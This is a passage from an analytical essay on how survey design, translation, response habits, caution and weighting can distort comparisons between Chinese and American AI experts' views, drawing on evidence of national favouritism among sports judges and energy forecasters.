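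Payment could also have affected who answered in different countries. AI Impacts first tried the survey on two small groups, offering a reward to only one. The paid group had a substantially higher response rate, so AI Impacts offered everyone $50. But the invitation warned that in some countries the payment service allowed only donations to charity. People there who mainly wanted the money had no reason to answer, unlike those who were curious about the topic.

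Grace and colleagues don't list those countries, so it is unclear which way the payment rule may have shifted the regional gap in fear of extinction. In the whole sample, respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave extinction a median probability of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. If the affected countries were mostly in Asia, the rule could have raised the Asian median and exaggerated the gap. If they were mostly elsewhere, it could have reduced the gap.

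### Whether questions about extinction deter sceptics

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many were written from an "existential-risk perspective", and that some asked people to assume HLMI would exist, an assumption not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen.

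Dietterich's point about assuming HLMI applies to the question of how good or bad its effects would be. This was the only question in the survey that respondents could not skip, so a researcher who rejected the premise had to invent an answer or quit.

Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers see existential risk as a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. Her team's invitation had described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so most of the sample can't have been people with a cause to promote.

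This is a good reply to the charge that the survey mainly attracted people who were already alarmed, but a weaker one to Dietterich, who knew what the questions were. The invitations linked to earlier editions, so other sceptics could also have seen the kind of questions asked before deciding whether to take part. Any who then declined would not appear in a count of skipped questions.

Critics disagree about which researchers are over-represented in these surveys. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that unconcerned researchers had not opened the survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Mitchell, who ignored her own invitation, guessed that junior people with less e-mail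 were more likely to reply. Citation figures from both surveys support her guess.

If sceptics did stay away, the survey's dates for HLMI are too early and its estimates of extinction risk too high. The effect on the regional gap depends on where those sceptics live. Some critics objected that AI Impacts was funded by supporters of effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible with given resources and has increasingly focused on danger from AI. That objection seems to have been most prominent in the United States and Europe, so Western sceptics may have stayed away more often than Asian ones. In that case, the true gaps in dates and extinction estimates would both be larger than the published ones, including the 11-year gap in dates. This is a guess, and testing it would require comparing the opinions of non-respondents in each region.

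### The form of the question

In 2023, asking for probabilities instead of years moved the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) from 17 years away to 34. This effect can't explain the 11-year regional gap by itself, because AI Impacts assigned the two question forms at random and Grace and colleagues combine both in their displayed results. It could contribute if the form affected answers more in one region than in another, but the direction of any such effect is unknown.

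Separate national surveys don't have this protection. If a Chinese team asked for probabilities and an American team asked for years, the Chinese respondents could seem to expect HLMI 17 years later even if the two groups agreed. Even surveys of the same conferences may not use the same questions. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), Zhang and colleagues reworded or altered many of the earlier survey's questions for their 2019 survey.

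Grace and colleagues cite a much larger effect from a study of college graduates, whose estimates of existential risk from AI fell by a factor of nearly a million when the question included example odds of unlikely events. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers' expertise and training in numbers might protect them from so large a shift. Other changes in wording make no visible difference. When AI Impacts added an example about bias to its definition of AI safety research for some of the 1,329 people who answered, both groups gave the field about the same priority.

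### Translation and the word *anquan*

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Chinese speakers use it for workplace safety, cybersecurity and national security. An American respondent who reads that AI safety deserves more attention may think of a system that ignores its instructions. A Chinese respondent who reads the same statement with *anquan* may also think of stolen data, hackers or threats to political stability.

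The Chinese question covers more dangers, so more people will find one that worries them. The translation would probably make Chinese support for "AI safety" look too high compared with American support. English reports on Chinese opinion can have the same bias if they translate a specialist's call for more protection against hacking as a fear of losing control of AI. The 2019 and 2023 surveys reduced the risk by defining AI safety research and giving examples, such as making algorithms interpretable to humans.

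Survey teams can check a translated question with *back-translation*. One translator translates the English question into Chinese, and a second, who hasn't seen the original, translates the Chinese back into English. The team then compares the two English texts. For their survey of students in Beijing, Corvino and Li translated "transformative AI" as a more common Chinese phrase that means "frontier AI". Back-translation would very likely have revealed the change, because the second translator would have written "frontier AI".

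But back-translation can easily miss the problem with *anquan*. The second translator knows the usual English phrase and writes "AI safety". The two English texts then match, even though Chinese readers understood something broader.

Interviews are better at finding this kind of mistake. An interviewer asks a few people in each country to answer the question aloud and explain what they think it covers. If the Americans talk about runaway systems and the Chinese talk about stolen data, the team can add a definition or split the question in two.

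AI Impacts tested its new questions in interviews with AI researchers and students. Based on these interviews, Grace and colleagues suspect that some people think of physical work when a question mentions "occupations" but not when it mentions "tasks". This may partly explain the 69-year difference between the forecasts for occupations and tasks, a difference that arose within a single language.

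Answering in a second language may also lead to mistakes. In 2023, 196 people gave probabilities that fell over time, such as a lower chance that HLMI would arrive by 2043 than by 2033, which is impossible. Grace and colleagues removed those answers. If people with weaker English made this mistake more often, this removed more answers from some countries than from others. The effect on the regional gap is unknown because nobody can tell what those respondents meant.

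### Habits in using a scale

A *response style* is a habit of answering in a certain way regardless of the question. Some people avoid the ends of a scale, others prefer them, and others tend to agree with any statement. If these habits differ between countries, average answers will differ too.

*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) compares how people in Germany and China rated 71 short statements about what AI might do, with −100% as the worst possible rating. The lowest German average was for the statement that AI knows all secrets, which everyone who rated it scored at −100%. The lowest Chinese average was −50%, for the misuse of AI by criminals. Chinese participants may have objected less strongly to everything, or they may have felt just as strongly but avoided extreme answers, in which case the difference in feeling would be smaller than it looks.

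Avoiding extremes can't explain all of the results, however, because it can pull a rating of −100% towards zero but can't make it positive. Chinese participants gave an average of +16.7% to AI knowing personal secrets and +50% to AI becoming part of human bodies, which Germans rated at −33.3%. These gaps must come from something else, such as a real difference of opinion, a difference in translation or a habit of agreeing.

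A habit of agreeing could affect opinions on autonomous weapons in particular. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public opinion in nine countries, used scales from 1 to 7, on which 4 is the middle. These are some of the averages for China:

| What Chinese respondents rated | Average |
| --- | --- |
| An AI-controlled defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention is appropriate | 4.98 |
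| Using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable | 4.98 |
| Machines must never decide over life and death without human control | 5.49 |
| Benefits of AI (four statements) | 5.24 |
| Risks of AI (four statements) | 4.56 |

On average, Chinese respondents approved of a system that kills without human intervention and agreed, to exactly the same degree, that such weapons are unacceptable. A survey with only one of these questions would have shown the Chinese public either supporting or opposing autonomous weapons, depending on which question it included. If respondents tend to agree with any statement they are given, the results will exaggerate support for the position stated in the question.

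Someone could consistently accept a defensive system and reject other autonomous weapons, so agreement with both statements doesn't necessarily reflect a habit of agreeing with survey statements in general. The averages also don't show whether the same people agreed with both. A questionnaire with equal numbers of statements for and against these weapons would largely cancel out the habit.

The 2019 governance survey allows a rough check on whether AI researchers with Chinese first degrees generally choose higher numbers. The simple average of the mean ratings for all 13 governance problems was 2.40 for this group and 2.38 for researchers with American first degrees. A general habit of choosing higher numbers is therefore unlikely to explain why the Chinese group rated US–China competition 0.36 points higher, or why it had more trust in technology companies. But most of these researchers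 worked outside China, so the check is less informative about surveys that Chinese teams run in Chinese.

### Caution

Some respondents may avoid answers that could get them into trouble. In its consent form, AI Impacts (2022) promised anonymity in anything it published. It also disclosed that it could share data with public authorities if lawfully ordered to, and that the survey software recorded each person's location and IP address. There is no evidence that anyone changed an answer because of this, but such a notice might well worry a researcher at a Chinese state university more than it would worry one in Toronto.

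Employers can also make people cautious. Zhang and colleagues asked researchers how much they trusted Google, Tencent and other companies, which may have employed some of them. People in industry were the least likely group in the 2023 comparison to reply. They may have been busier than academics, or their companies may have discouraged them from speaking to outsiders.

In China, caution would push answers towards the official position. Surveys there would overstate trust in the Chinese government and support for its regulation of AI, and so exaggerate the gap with the United States. Among Chinese researchers living in America, caution could have the opposite effect, because praising the Chinese military might seem risky there. The Chinese respondents to the 2019 survey were mostly in this second group, so caution could have raised or lowered their trust ratings.

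It is also unknown whether caution makes people overstate or understate their fear of extinction. Chinese leaders now speak of "loss of control", and some American companies endorse warnings about advanced AI, so a cautious employee in either country might sound more worried than they are.

### A list experiment

A *list experiment* estimates how many people hold a sensitive opinion without asking any of them to reveal it. Suppose a team wants to know how many researchers in a country would refuse to work on weapons for its army. It randomly divides 800 researchers into two groups of 400. The first group sees four harmless statements, such as "I reviewed a conference paper this year" and "I prefer universities to companies". Each person says how many of the four are true for them, but not which ones. The second group sees the same four statements and a fifth, "I would refuse to work on weapons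 for my country's army."

Say the first group reports an average of 2.10 true statements and the second 2.38. Random assignment makes the groups alike apart from chance, so the team attributes the difference to the fifth statement:

2.38 − 2.10 = 0.28.

An estimated 28% would refuse. If only 15% said so when asked directly, about 13% of the researchers would seem to have hidden their view. The team could repeat this in a second country and compare the two estimates, which should be less affected by caution than the direct answers.

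The method has a high price in precision. If the number of true statements has a standard deviation of 1 within each group, the standard error of the estimate is

√(1/400 + 1/400) ≈ 0.07,

or seven percentage points, against little more than one point for a direct question to all 800 people. The 13 points of apparent concealment are less than two standard errors, so they could still be chance. For a gap between two countries with 800 respondents each, the standard error would be about ten points, and the true shares would have to differ by about 28 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference.

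The team should also choose the four harmless statements so that few people would accept all of them, because anyone who answers "five" reveals that the sensitive statement is true for them. The calculation also assumes that adding the sensitive statement doesn't change how people count the other four. The list protects each respondent but doesn't hide the topic, so a government or an employer could still object to the survey.

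The largest known survey sample of AI researchers working in China is the 300 or so who answered University College London's survey in 2024. A list experiment that split them into two groups of 150 would give an estimate with a standard error of almost 12 percentage points, so it could detect only very widespread concealment.

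## Evidence that experts favour their own country

Even if sampling, wording and caution do not explain a gap between Chinese and American experts, the gap may not be favouritism, because one group may know more. To test for favouritism, researchers need experts from several countries to judge the same things. They can then compare those judgements with the truth, once it is known, or with the judgements of experts whose countries have no stake in the answer.

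Hardly any research on AI experts meets these conditions, but research on skiing and skating judges often does. Judges from several countries score every performance, and the results usually show who gave which score.

### Separating favouritism from generosity

Researchers who study judges treat each score as a sum:

Sⱼₚ = qₚ + lⱼ + βhⱼₚ + eⱼₚ

Here Sⱼₚ is the score that judge *j* gives performance *p*, qₚ is the quality of the performance, and lⱼ is the judge's general leniency. hⱼₚ equals 1 if the judge and the athlete come from the same country and 0 otherwise, so β is the number of extra points a judge gives a compatriot. eⱼₚ is random error.

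Researchers can't observe the quality of a performance directly, so they estimate it from the other judges' scores. They estimate a judge's leniency by comparing her usual scores with her colleagues'. Suppose the neutral judges give a Canadian skier 80 on average and a Canadian judge gives 84. If she also gives foreign skiers three points more than her colleagues do, she has favoured her compatriot by 84 − 80 − 3 = 1 point, not four. Braeunig (2025) warns in the review *National bias in international sports judging* that ignoring leniency can seriously distort the result, and lists several studies that don't correct for it.

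### Skiing and skating judges

Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, analysed 29,383 scores by 55 judges from 16 countries in freeski halfpipe, a sport in which skiers perform tricks in a large channel of snow. Before the 2018/19 season, five judges scored each run from 0 to 100 and the skier received the average. In those years, judges gave compatriots 0.365 points more than the rest of the panel did for the same run, after allowing for leniency (standard error 0.119), so chance is an unlikely explanation. When judges scored a male compatriot, they gave the highest score on the panel in 28% of runs, compared with the 20% expected of impartial judges.

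At the 2022 Winter Olympics, judges favoured compatriots in both figure skating and snowboarding, according to Braeunig (2025), in *Patriotic bias in sports judging*.

| Scores | Judges | Extra points for compatriots | Scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freeski halfpipe, before the 2018/19 season | 29 | 0.37 | 0 to 100 |
| Snowboarding, 2022 Olympics | 8 | 0.36 | 0 to 100 |
| Figure skating, single elements such as jumps, 2022 Olympics | 46 | 0.27 | −5 to 5 |
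| Figure skating, broader qualities such as composition, 2022 Olympics | 46 | 0.11 | 0.25 to 10 |

Braeunig calls favouritism in snowboarding negligible, at 0.01 standard deviations compared with 0.12 in figure skating. But he divided by the standard deviation of all scores, which was as high as 27.9 points in snowboarding, probably because a fall ruins a run. It is better to compare favouritism with how much judges disagree about the same run. In men's freeski, that disagreement was 2.18 points, and favouritism was 16% of it. If snowboarding judges disagree about as much, their figure is also around 16%. Krumer and colleagues cite 47% for figure skating, so skating judges still look more partial, but by a factor of about three instead of nine.

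Researchers disagree about how much judges' national bias affects athletes' results. In freeski, one judge's extra 0.365 points raised the average of five scores by only 0.07. In ski jumping, the University of Amsterdam paper *Do preferences rather than performance decide who becomes an Olympic champion?* (2022) puts the bias at 0.3 style points or more and claims it could change almost 20% of final rankings. In *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* (2014), the Dartmouth economist Eric Zitzewitz found that having a judge from their own country gave jumpers no advantage, because the other four judges marked them down slightly. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2022) found no such reaction in seven later seasons.

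If the other judges do mark a jumper down to compensate for a compatriot judge's favouritism, comparing his scores with theirs makes him look more partial than he is. In figure skating, however, Zitzewitz found that skaters with a compatriot on the panel also got higher scores from the other judges, which he takes as a sign of vote trading. In that case the comparison understates the favouritism, and by his account most of the benefit of having a compatriot on the panel came from the trading.

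### Loyalty, careers, shared taste and wishful thinking

The extra points alone don't show whether a judge acted out of loyalty or career interest. The best evidence for career incentives is that the two sports show opposite patterns, which loyalty alone wouldn't produce. Zitzewitz finds that the international ski-jumping federation, which chooses that sport's Olympic judges, picks the least biased, while the national federations that choose figure-skating judges for the Olympics pick the most biased. Ski-jumping judges also show less favouritism at minor events, apparently to protect their chance of an Olympic post, while skating judges show more.

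Governments nominate the members of some AI panels, including the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report. If the skating pattern holds for AI panels, these nominees could favour their own country more than experts chosen by an international body would, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Scrutiny also affects how much experts favour their own country. After a scandal at the 2002 Olympics, skating's international federation stopped revealing which judge gave which score. Favouritism then grew by about 20%, even though anonymity could have protected judges from pressure at home. Surveys of AI experts also promise anonymity, which spares partisan respondents embarrassment, though it may also help cautious ones answer honestly.

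Freeski provides less certain evidence of how judges respond to rules. From the 2018/19 season, organisers dropped the highest and lowest scores for each run and publicly marked them as deleted. The extra points judges gave compatriots fell from 0.365 to 0.125, but the fall of 0.240 had a standard error of 0.168, so it could be chance. Krumer and colleagues tested 11 overlapping samples, and the fall was significant at the 5% level only in men's finals. Their conclusion that judges became more sincere is plausible but weakly supported. An automatic alert for unusually large gaps between scores, introduced a season later, could also have made judges more careful.

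Judges may also favour athletes from their own country because they have similar tastes. Figure skating judges favour compatriots more than snowboarding judges do. Braeunig thinks this is because skaters and their judges come up through the same national clubs, while snowboarders train and compete internationally from early on. He concedes that skating's more complex scoring or other differences could be responsible. The two sports also appoint judges differently, though he doubts that this mattered much at the Olympics.

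Better evidence for taste comes from judges who seem to favour athletes from similar cultures. Scholten, Schneemann and Deutscher found this in ski jumping, in *The Impact of Age on Nationality Bias and Cultural Proximity Bias*. An older study that Braeunig cites found correlations between the scores of East and West German skating judges, whose governments were on opposite sides of the Cold War. A judge who prefers the style of skating he grew up with helps his country only by accident. So a positive β is necessary to show national bias, but it isn't enough to prove it.

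Wishful thinking hardly arises for a judge who has just watched the performance, but it could easily affect a forecast. These comparisons would help to separate the explanations among experts who make forecasts:

| Explanation | Question that would test it |
| --- | --- |
| Loyalty | Does the gap shrink when experts know that no decision depends on their answers? |
| Career incentives | Does the gap change with who appoints the experts or sees their answers? |
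| Shared information | Does the gap shrink when both groups read the same evidence, and were the home experts more accurate before that? |
| Wishful thinking | Does the gap remain when experts answer in private and earn money for accuracy? |

Paying experts for accuracy helps distinguish loyalty from wishful thinking. An expert who exaggerates out of loyalty knows what he really believes and can report it once exaggeration costs him money, whereas a wishful expert believes his optimistic forecast and will bet on it.

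### Forecasts of energy costs

Energy experts' work is more like that of AI experts, since they forecast how a technology will develop. *The Future Costs of Nuclear Power Using Multiple Expert Elicitations* (Diaz Anadon, Nemet and Verdolini, 2013) compared American and European forecasts of what nuclear power would cost. Its table *Estimates of expert's elicited 50th percentile of overnight capital cost* uses data from three elicitations of expected 2030 costs.

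The American experts' median expected cost was 22% lower than the Europeans'. The experts expected each doubling of public research spending to cut costs by 8%, so the national gap was about as large as the effect they expected from three doublings, or eight times the spending (0.92³ ≈ 0.78). Industry experts and academics differed even more, with industry experts expecting costs 32% higher than academics did.

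Diaz Anadon and colleagues measured a national difference, but it can't be called bias yet. The cost of reactors in 2030 is still unknown, and the Americans' lower forecasts may be right. Low forecasts also don't clearly serve American interests, because European companies sell reactors too and have the same reason to want them to look cheap.

The gap did not recur for solar power. Verdolini, Diaz Anadon and colleagues (2015), in *The Effects of Expert Selection, Elicitation Design, and R&D Assumptions*, found that nationality had no effect on experts' central estimates. They had only 65 experts from five studies, so they could have missed a moderate gap, but the result still counts against the idea that Americans are more optimistic about energy technology in general.

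European experts were more confident than Americans about nuclear costs, but some of the solar analyses suggest the opposite. *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence* (Nemet, Diaz Anadon and Verdolini, 2016), the broadest of the three comparisons, pooled 16 elicitations with 169 experts on five technologies. It found that Europeans were generally more confident, though the effect of country varied by technology. If national gaps change this much between nuclear and solar power, a gap in forecasts of high-level machine intelligence is a poor guide to how the same experts would differ about chips.

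### International-relations scholars and geopolitical forecasters

Scholars of international relations and people who forecast world events would be an even closer match, because they judge the behaviour of states, including their own. But no cross-national study of either group seems to have estimated how much its members favour their own country. Surveys can show that scholars in two rival countries blame different governments for a crisis, but not which scholars are wrong, because there is no later outcome to check blame against. Scholars in other countries may not be neutral either, just as skating judges who trade votes are not.

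Forecasts have the advantage that they can be checked against what happens. For example, forecasters from countries A and B might answer 20 yes-or-no questions about a dispute between the two countries, all phrased so that "yes" is good for A. If A's forecasters give "yes" an average probability of 70% and B's give it 50%, an error by either group could explain the 20-point gap until the answers are known. If 14 of the answers turn out to be "yes", A's forecasters were right on average and probably knew more. If ten do, A's forecasters were 20 points too high on average, and favouritism or wishful thinking becomes a serious explanation.

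Even then, 20 questions would be too few to establish bias. If each event had a 50% chance, the share that happened would have a standard error of √(0.25/20) ≈ 11 percentage points, so A's forecasters could have been unlucky. With 100 questions, the standard error would be five points. Both figures assume that the events are independent, but a single battle could decide several questions, so a real study would need questions from many disputes.

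The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's monthly forecasts could support an analysis of this kind if its organisers published members' countries.

### Trust in American and Chinese companies

The trust ratings in the 2019 governance survey come closest to the sports design, because researchers educated in the United States and in China both rated Western and Chinese companies. Let Q be the true difference in trustworthiness between the Western and the Chinese companies. Let *a* be the American-educated group's favouritism towards Western companies, and *c* the China-educated group's favouritism towards Chinese ones. Subtracting each group's trust in Chinese companies from its trust in Western ones removes general leniency and leaves

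- Q + *a* for the American-educated group;
- Q − *c* for the China-educated group.

Q cancels out of the difference between these two, leaving *a* + *c*. In the survey, this difference was positive and far too large to be due to chance. So if both groups knew the companies equally well, at least one group favoured its own country. The survey can't show which, because the same total could come entirely from the Americans, entirely from the Chinese or from both.

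A neutral third group would help separate Q, the gap in trust that unbiased researchers would report, from each group's lean towards its own side. In an invented example, the gap is 0.8 points among American-educated researchers, 0.2 among China-educated ones and 0.5 among Europeans. If the Europeans are neutral, Q is 0.5 and each of the other groups leans 0.3 points towards its own side. But Europeans may lean towards an ally's companies, as some sports judges seem to do for athletes from allied countries. If they lean by 0.2 points, Q is only 0.3, the American lean rises to 0.5 and the Chinese lean falls to 0.1. Researchers from Brazil, India and Indonesia would therefore be useful additions to the neutral group.

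A researcher's "own" side is also less clear than that of a judge whose country is listed beside his name. Some of the China-educated emigrants in the survey may have had Western employers, and loyalty to those employers could have partly offset any loyalty to China. In that case, *c* would be too low an estimate for researchers who stayed in China.

Each person rated only one of the two militaries, so a comparison can't adjust for how much each person trusts institutions in general and has to rely on chance to make the two groups alike. A new survey could fix this cheaply by asking everyone about both militaries.

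### AI forecasts that could be scored

Most forecasts of AI risk can't be used to test whether experts favour their own country. An estimate that AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction can't be scored, because the question stays open for as long as anyone is alive, and neither a high nor a low estimate clearly favours any country. Forecasts about each country's models and chips are more suitable, because researchers will be able to score many of them within a year or two.

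| Question | What would settle it | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How far will the best Chinese model be behind the best American one on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the end of 2027? | Epoch's published scores | Companies may keep their strongest models private |
| What share of Nvidia's total computing capacity will Huawei's chips provide in 2027? | Agreed independent estimates | Analysts may disagree about Huawei's output |
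| How many months will a Chinese company need to match the best American model of January 2027? | The same tests for both models | Results may depend on which tests are used |
| How many serious incidents will AI companies in each country report in 2027? | Public reports | Companies in one country may hide more |

The organisers would have to decide in advance how to settle each question, and people in both countries should write the rules. Otherwise, a Chinese forecaster who expects an American institute to underrate Chinese models could give a low forecast without having a low opinion of the models.

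Questions that favour neither side, such as when any company will reach a given score, would also help. They would show how optimistic each expert is about AI in general, just as scores for foreign athletes show how generous a sports judge is.

A modest panel could detect a fairly small difference. If 100 Chinese and 100 American experts forecast the length of the American lead, and forecasts within each group have a standard deviation of four months, the standard error of the gap is

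√(4²/100 + 4²/100) ≈ 0.57 months.

The study would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 1.6 months, which is useful because one recent estimate puts the whole lead at six to seven months. Determining which group favours its own country would be harder and would take many questions, as in the border dispute.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have scored AI experts' forecasts by nationality. Published forecasts by individual specialists can't replace such a study, because specialists choose when to make them and seldom answer the same question. For example, Anthropic has cited an estimate that Huawei's capacity will be 2% of Nvidia's in 2027. This can be checked soon, but if it proves too low, one error by one group of analysts won't establish a national pattern.

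Researchers would also have to decide beforehand what counts as favouritism. In sports judging, it means giving a compatriot a higher score. In an AI race, an expert may serve her country, or her own budget, by saying that the country is falling behind. The American executives who warn about China's progress and the Chinese defence writers who fear their own forces are behind show no wishful thinking about their own side, but some may exaggerate for a purpose. A test for favouritism would therefore need to look for exaggerated pessimism as well as boasting.

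### Changing only the flag

Opinions about autonomous weapons have no correct answer to check them against, but an experiment can test for national bias by holding the weapon constant. Officers or engineers in several countries would read the same description of an autonomous tank-hunting drone, except that the armed forces using it would be randomly assigned as American, Chinese, Russian or Brazilian. If American respondents accept the drone more readily when American forces use it than when Chinese forces do, and Chinese respondents do the opposite, the drone's technical features can't explain the difference.

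The respondents could still have reasons other than loyalty. An American might believe that Chinese commanders get less legal advice, and a Chinese engineer might believe that American forces are more likely to start a war. Researchers could test this by giving half of the respondents the same facts about legal review and rules of engagement. If the gap nearly vanished for that half, different beliefs about the armies would explain most of it. If it stayed the same, favouritism would become a more likely explanation, although respondents might not have believed the facts. Researchers could adapt Lushenko's experiment by adding the flag to the features it varies.

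## Weighting and correcting for nationality

Anyone who combines answers from several countries has to decide how much each answer counts. Even counting every respondent equally is a decision, because it gives the most influence to whichever country supplied the most respondents. The choice of weights depends on whose view the result should represent, and no formula can settle that.

Suppose 80 American and 20 Chinese experts estimate the risk of an accident with military AI. A result meant to represent researchers should weight each country's answers by its share of the world's researchers. Treaty drafters might prefer equal weight for each country, since both governments would have to sign. Someone who thinks that everybody exposed to a danger should count equally could weight by population. That assumes Chinese experts share the views of the Chinese public, but experts and the public often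 answer the same survey question differently. An insurer who only wants an accurate number would rely on whoever has forecast best, even if they all came from one country.

### Post-stratification

The usual remedy for a sample that doesn't match its target is post-stratification, which reweights answers so that each group counts in proportion to its share of a chosen population. If group *k* has the average answer mₖ and makes up a share Wₖ of that population, the result is

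M = W₁m₁ + W₂m₂ + … + Wₖmₖ.

Sometimes an analyst knows how many researchers work in each country and how many work in industry, but not how many work in industry in each country. *Raking* adjusts the weights to fit the shares by country, then the shares by sector, and repeats until both fit. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) uses raking to match the age and education of Americans who use AI assistants.

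A survey of specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, shows how much such weights can matter. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) compared their 327 respondents with the membership of the field's main scientific society. The United States supplied 58% of respondents but only 35% of members, while China supplied 3% of respondents and 9% of members, and India 1% and 5%. The published results are unweighted percentages of respondents, so American opinion counts for more than it would if the results were weighted to match the society's membership.

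On one question this may have decided which side had the majority. Overall, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, but the figure was 61% in the United States and 31% in Europe. If Americans made up 58% of those who took a side, about 37% of everyone else agreed. Cutting the American share to 35% gives

0.35 × 61 + 0.65 × 37 ≈ 45%.

The standard error is nearly three points, so neither 51% nor 45% shows which view most NLP researchers held in 2022. But changing the weights moved the result by more than sampling error typically would.

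Post-stratification assumes that the people who answered resemble the people in their group who didn't. Only about ten of the respondents came from China, and adjusting the sample to match the society's membership would triple their weight. Michael and colleagues suspect that they reached too few people in Asia because they relied on Twitter and their own contacts. If those ten were unusually well connected abroad, tripling their weight would give more influence to well-connected Chinese researchers while leaving the others unrepresented.

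Analysts can make the assumption more plausible by matching on more traits. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reweights its respondents to resemble everyone contacted in terms of field, publications, citations, academic age and previous use of AI. It does not list country among these traits. The method still assumes that, among people who are alike on all the listed traits, the decision to reply is unrelated to the answer. The paper also caps the largest 1% of weights so that a few respondents from groups that rarely reply can't dominate the result, which leaves those groups slightly under-represented.

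For forecasts of high-level machine intelligence, an analyst would reweight the regional probability curves and find the year in which the combined curve reaches 50%. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, reweighting people with Asian first degrees against everyone else would move the headline date by less than 11 years, the gap between the two groups' dates. Reweighting the extinction estimates requires the individual answers, because an average of the regional medians is not the median of the reweighted group.

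### US–China competition, reweighted

In the 2019 governance survey, researchers rated the importance of managing US–China competition from 0 to 3. Zhang and colleagues report a mean rating of 1.84 for the 47 people whose first degree was from Asia (standard error 0.13), 1.59 for the 42 from Europe (0.12) and 1.86 for the 44 from North America (0.12).

Of all respondents, 39% had a first degree from Asia, 29% from Europe and 27% from North America. Weighting the regional means by these shares gives

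(0.39 × 1.84 + 0.29 × 1.59 + 0.27 × 1.86) / 0.95 ≈ 1.77.

Dividing by 0.95 is necessary because the three shares leave out people who studied elsewhere. Weighting by workplace instead (12%, 33% and 54%) more than halves Asia's share and doubles North America's, but the result is still 1.77 because the two regions have almost the same mean. The workplace version is approximate because it applies workplace shares to groups defined by first degree. The survey has no published regional means by workplace for this question.

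The result changes once China and the United States become the groups. Their means are 2.26 and 1.90, so half the weight each gives 2.08, with a standard error of

√(0.5² × 0.18² + 0.5² × 0.12²) ≈ 0.11.

Unequal weights usually cost precision. Leslie Kish's *effective sample size* estimates how many equally weighted respondents would give the same precision:

n_eff = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²).

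If all the weights are equal, the effective sample size, n_eff, is *n*. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI* (2026) uses an American poll whose 5,410 weighted respondents have an effective sample size of 3,993. In the table, each person's weight is their group's weight divided by the number of people in the group.

| Groups | Weight for each group | Mean rating | Standard error | Respondents | Effective sample size |
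| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asia, Europe, North America | Share of first degrees | 1.77 | 0.07 | 133 | 131 |
| Asia, Europe, North America | Share of workplaces | 1.77 | 0.08 | 133 | 103 |
| Asia, Europe, North America | One third each | 1.76 | 0.07 | 133 | 133 |
| China, United States | Half each | 2.08 | 0.11 | 56 | 47 |
| China, United States | Population, about 4 to 1 | 2.19 | 0.15 | 56 | 26 |

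Any weighted average of the three regions must fall between 1.59 and 1.86, the lowest and highest regional means. Separating China from the rest of Asia therefore matters more than any choice of weights. On preventing mass surveillance, the same regrouping lowers the average from about 2.6 to 2.3, because the China-educated group rated that problem only 2.10.

Both 1.77 and 2.08 are legitimate averages. The lower one estimates what researchers who publish at these conferences think. The higher one gives the two countries equal weight, which makes it depend heavily on 17 people. If one of them had answered 0 instead of 3, it would have fallen by almost 0.09. Most of the 17 probably worked outside China, so equal weighting still leaves out people who know the subject from inside the country.

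### Borrowing strength for small groups

*Multilevel regression with post-stratification* (MRP) is meant for groups with too few respondents to analyse separately. The analyst first fits a model that predicts answers from traits such as country, seniority and type of employer. In the model, countries vary around a common average, so the estimate for a country with few respondents is pulled towards that average, while the estimate for a country with many barely changes. The analyst then predicts an answer for every combination of traits, such as senior academics in India, and weights each prediction by the number of such people in the target population.

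A simplified version, without the other traits, shows how strong the pull can be. Let *m* be a country's observed mean, *s* its standard error, M the common average and τ the typical distance of a country's true mean from M. The model's estimate is

(m/s² + M/τ²) / (1/s² + 1/τ²).

For the China-educated group, *m* is 2.26 and *s* is 0.18, and M can be set at 1.77. If countries typically differ from the average by 0.2 points (τ = 0.2), the estimate is 2.04. It falls to 1.89 if τ is 0.1 and rises to 2.18 if τ is 0.4. Data from dozens of countries give a good idea of τ, but with only three or four, the estimate depends largely on the value the analyst assumes.

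Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) is better at estimating an overall average than at showing whether countries differ, because it pulls estimates for small groups towards the average. It could therefore hide a distinctive Chinese view if a survey had few Chinese respondents. Information about each country, such as its access to advanced chips, can reduce the problem, because the model then pulls China's estimate towards those of countries in a similar position. MRP also needs a count of AI researchers for each combination of country, seniority and employer. Conference author lists could supply a rough count, but it would leave out weapons engineers and most people in industry who don't publish.

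### Equal weight per country

Weighting countries equally does not require knowing how many researchers each one has. *Conditional Values* (2026) uses this method for public attitudes to AI in 24 national samples from the World Values Survey, covering 33,803 people who had a favourable or unfavourable view. The study states that its result describes the average of those 24 samples, not the world.

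Expert surveys often have too few respondents in some countries to weight countries equally. If one country has 300 respondents and another has five, equal weighting reduces the effective sample size from 305 to about 20. Half of the result depends on five people, who may all work in the same department.

The result also depends on what counts as a country. If China, the United States and each of the 27 members of the European Union have equal weight, EU experts' answers make up 93% of the result. If the EU counts as one country, they make up a third. Counting the 27 members separately would make sense for a question about a General Assembly vote, since each has its own vote, but it would be odd to give Malta's experts as much weight as China's on a question about chip export controls.

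### Cooke's method

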